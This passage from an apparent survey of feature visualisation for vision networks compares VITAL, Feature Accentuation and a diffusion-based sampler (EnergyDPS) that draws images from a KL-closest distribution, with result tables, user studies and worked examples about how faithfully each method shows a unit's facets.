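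For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit. Grass behind a bird then has less influence on the visualisation of a unit that responds to beaks. The main version for class logits leaves relevance out, so its loss does not involve the logit. The picture shows how the network represents photographs of the class, including anything in them that does not affect the logit. When they added relevance for "agaric", a mushroom, only the cap and the colour of its underside remained.

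They scored class images by whether the network itself assigned them to the right class and whether CLIP did:

| Network | Method | Correct class, same network | Correct class, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fourier method of 2017 | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-32, a vision transformer | Fourier method of 2017 | 17.0% | 10.3% |
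| ViT-L-32, a vision transformer | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| ViT-L-32, a vision transformer | VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% |

In the ResNet-50 comparison, CLIP recognised 69.1% of the real photographs and a slightly smaller share of VITAL's images. Methods that maximise a class logit can still get the low scores in the third column, because other logits may rise further. Görgün and colleagues also found irrelevant content in MACO's images that misled the classifier.

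Much of VITAL's success with CLIP comes from the reference images. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.3%, while ResNet-50's stayed at 99.9%. The classifier's response is therefore weak evidence that the picture shows the right thing.

### Two user studies of VITAL

In the first study, 58 people rated how well class images matched the class name and how well images for hidden units matched photographs that activate those units. They then described other class images in their own words, without seeing the class name. VITAL did best in all three parts. The comparison with photographs favours VITAL because it builds its images to resemble such photographs. The free descriptions are better evidence. Their median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

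In the second study, 42 people took a version of the covered-photograph test that Zimmermann and colleagues designed in 2021. For nine hidden units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. For four class logits, the figures were 100%, 93% and 90%. The exact percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method for the hidden units and 42 for the logits, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers on the hidden units and three on the logits. Participants in 2021 did much worse with optimised images, so these questions were probably easier. The study also lacked a comparison group without reference images, so its results don't measure how much any of the methods helped.

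### One picture for each group of photographs

VITAL produces several images of a class by changing the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues divided the training photographs of each of three classes into ten clusters, then made one image per cluster, using the 50 photographs nearest its centre as references. On a map of the network's features, the images spread over the whole class.

The grouping matters because the algorithm averages over its references. If a channel that detects produce has an activation of 4 throughout photographs of grocery aisles and 0 throughout photographs of storefronts, an even mix of the two gives a target of 2, which matches neither group.

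VITAL also clusters the patches that activate hidden units. For channel 485 of a ResNet-50 layer, MACO's image strongly activated the unit but mixed unrelated content, while VITAL produced separate images of a burrito and a dog's body. For channel 1524, VITAL produced separate images of a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a songbird. These separations are much cleaner than a diversity term usually achieves.

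However, as with the multifaceted visualisation of 2016, someone has to choose the number of clusters, and the method cannot show facets missing from the photographs.

### Starting from a particular photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses a photograph as the starting point and changes it to raise a unit's activation. To keep the result close to the photograph x₀, the algorithm maximises

a(τ(x)) − λ·‖f_ℓ(τ(x)) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖

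where f_ℓ gives the activations of a chosen layer ℓ. In each step it applies the same random crop and noise, τ, to both images, and it averages over 16 such transformations. With λ = 0, the photograph soon gives way to an ordinary optimised image. With a large λ, it hardly changes.

The choice of layer matters as much as λ. The penalty worked best at early layers. A penalty on pixel differences allows only faint patterns spread over the whole image, and a penalty at a late layer lets distortions appear everywhere. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues had no success in 2016 when they penalised movement away from the starting image in fc7, one of AlexNet's last layers. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

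Each photograph gives a different result, but the variety comes from the photographs, so ten different results do not mean that the unit has ten facets. *Feature Accentuation* includes a cautionary example in which the algorithm added features of a school bus to a photograph of an iguana, although "school bus" was one of the logits that the iguana suppressed most. As a remedy, the paper proposes displaying changes only where a separate method finds that the original photograph activated the unit.

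The paper also applied Geirhos and colleagues' check, which compares a visualisation's activations inside the network with those of photographs. On average, accentuated images of a class were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The penalty partly ensures this because it keeps one layer's activations close to those of a photograph.

An image can also have a high average similarity to a class's photographs because it blends different kinds of them. Suppose half the photographs have activations along a direction u and half along a perpendicular direction v. The average cosine similarity between photographs is about 0.5, but an image whose activations blend u and v equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each photograph.

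### The closest distribution to natural images

The methods described so far each produce particular images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a unit by a probability distribution over images instead. The unit's mean activation over this distribution should equal a required value, m, and the distribution should otherwise differ as little as possible from that of natural images.

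Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and q(x) its probability under the new distribution. Zhou and colleagues measure the difference with the KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ over x of q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x)·exp(βa(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the non-negative number that brings the mean activation to m. To see why, take any other distribution q whose mean activation is at least m. The definition of q_β gives log p(x) = log q_β(x) − βa(x) + log Z. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

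KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β·E_q[a] − log Z

The last term is the same for every q. The middle term is at least βm, and it equals βm when q is q_β. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q is q_β. So q_β is closer to p than any other distribution with the required mean.

A small example shows how this differs from keeping only the images above a threshold. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 for 90% of natural images, 1 for 9% and 2 for 1%. Keeping images with an activation of at least 1 gives a mean of 1.1. With β = 2.40, q_β has the same mean:

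| Activation | Natural images | Threshold at 1 | q_β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| KL divergence from natural images | 0 | 2.30 | 1.51 |

Nine-tenths of the images selected by the threshold only just meet it, a bias that Zhou and colleagues criticise. The solution q_β has more images with the highest activation and is still closer to p, but 29% of its images do not activate the unit at all. A requirement on the mean allows this, just as the average threshold of Cadena and colleagues allowed one weak image in a set. A researcher who shows only four samples should therefore check the activation of each.

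Ordinary feature visualisation looks for the highest point of a similar distribution, with the regulariser in place of p. In many dimensions, the highest point can be unlike any typical sample. If every pixel follows an independent bell curve around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but almost every sample is noisy. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimised images are atypical for the same reason. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* already sampled from a similar product in 2016, with a classifier's probability in place of exp(βa(x)).

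### Sampling with a diffusion model

To draw from q_β, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model of natural images, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adds one operation to each step. From the current noisy image x_i, the model predicts the finished image x̂₀. The algorithm measures the unit's activation on that prediction, and the next image is

x_(i−1) = (the usual denoising step from x_i) + ζ_i·β·∇a(x̂₀)

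where ζ_i is a step size and the gradient is with respect to x_i. Neither network needs further training.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the sampler targets q_β under certain conditions. In practice, a very noisy image could still become many different finished images, but the algorithm uses only one prediction. Early predictions tend to be blurred averages of them, so the proportions of different facets may not be exactly right.

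They tested the sampler, EnergyDPS, on features from a sparse autoencoder variant applied to DINOv3, a large vision network. The comparison included MACO and DiffExplainer, which looks for a text prompt that makes an image generator activate the feature. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs. On 100 random features, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second quality measure, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer nearly tied, scoring 6.78 and 6.75 respectively.

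Zhou and colleagues also ran a blinded study, because quality scores do not measure whether the images explain anything. Four people and two language models saw four images per feature, described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The language models also ranked EnergyDPS first. This is a fair test of whether a set has an obvious theme, but four images of one facet could score higher than four images that cover several. The raters were not asked to predict a feature's response to new images.

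Zhou and colleagues guided the sampler with both a feature's activation and CLIP's score for a fixed text prompt. As they increased the prompt's weight, the content of the images changed greatly, while the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They regard this as a distortion, because the prompt takes over from the feature. The result bears on faceted visualisation, in which Goh and colleagues steer images towards a theme on purpose. In both cases, a strong activation does not show that the unit mainly responds to the researcher's theme.

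### A facet that makes up one image in twenty

Suppose that 95% of the natural images of a class show one facet, 5% show another, and the class logit a(x) is equally high for both. The factor exp(βa(x)) is then the same for both facets, so a perfect sampler keeps the ratio of 95 to 5. The probability that ten independent samples all miss the rare facet is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 samples.

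A diversity term does not depend on how common each facet is. Suppose a unit has one common facet and one rare one, every image has an activation of 10, and similarity is 0.9 within a facet and 0.4 between facets. Under the earlier scoring rule, two images of the common facet score 20 − 1.8w, and one image of each facet scores 20 − 0.8w. The mixed pair scores higher for any positive weight w, although the optimiser may not find it. In a batch of ten, the score is highest with five images of each facet. A reader of that set would learn that the rare facet exists but might think it is as common as the other.

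For the same reason, the diversity term can favour unnatural images. Suppose adding a strange pattern to an image of the common facet lowers its activation to 9.5 and its similarity to an ordinary image of that facet to 0.1. The altered and ordinary images together score 19.5 − 0.2w, which is higher than the score of the two real facets once w exceeds 0.83. If the altered image is a million times less likely than the ordinary one among natural images, a sampler will practically never draw it. A regulariser strong enough to penalise the pattern would also help the diversity term avoid such images.

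Sampling represents facets less fairly when their activations differ. If the rare facet's activation is higher by 1, its share rises from 5% to 13% at β = 1 and to 51% at β = 3. If its activation is lower by 1, its share falls to 0.3% at β = 3, so strong guidance can hide a weaker facet almost as completely as gradient ascent does.

One could combine the approaches by drawing 100 samples, discarding those with low activation and keeping the ten that differ most. When the facets are equally strong, the chance of drawing no image of the rare one falls to 0.6%, and the differences are between images to which the diffusion model assigns high probability. The proportions in the full sample would still show which facet is common. The drawback is that EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than optimisation. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural inputs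 that are important to how the network behaves, and drawing more samples would not recover them.
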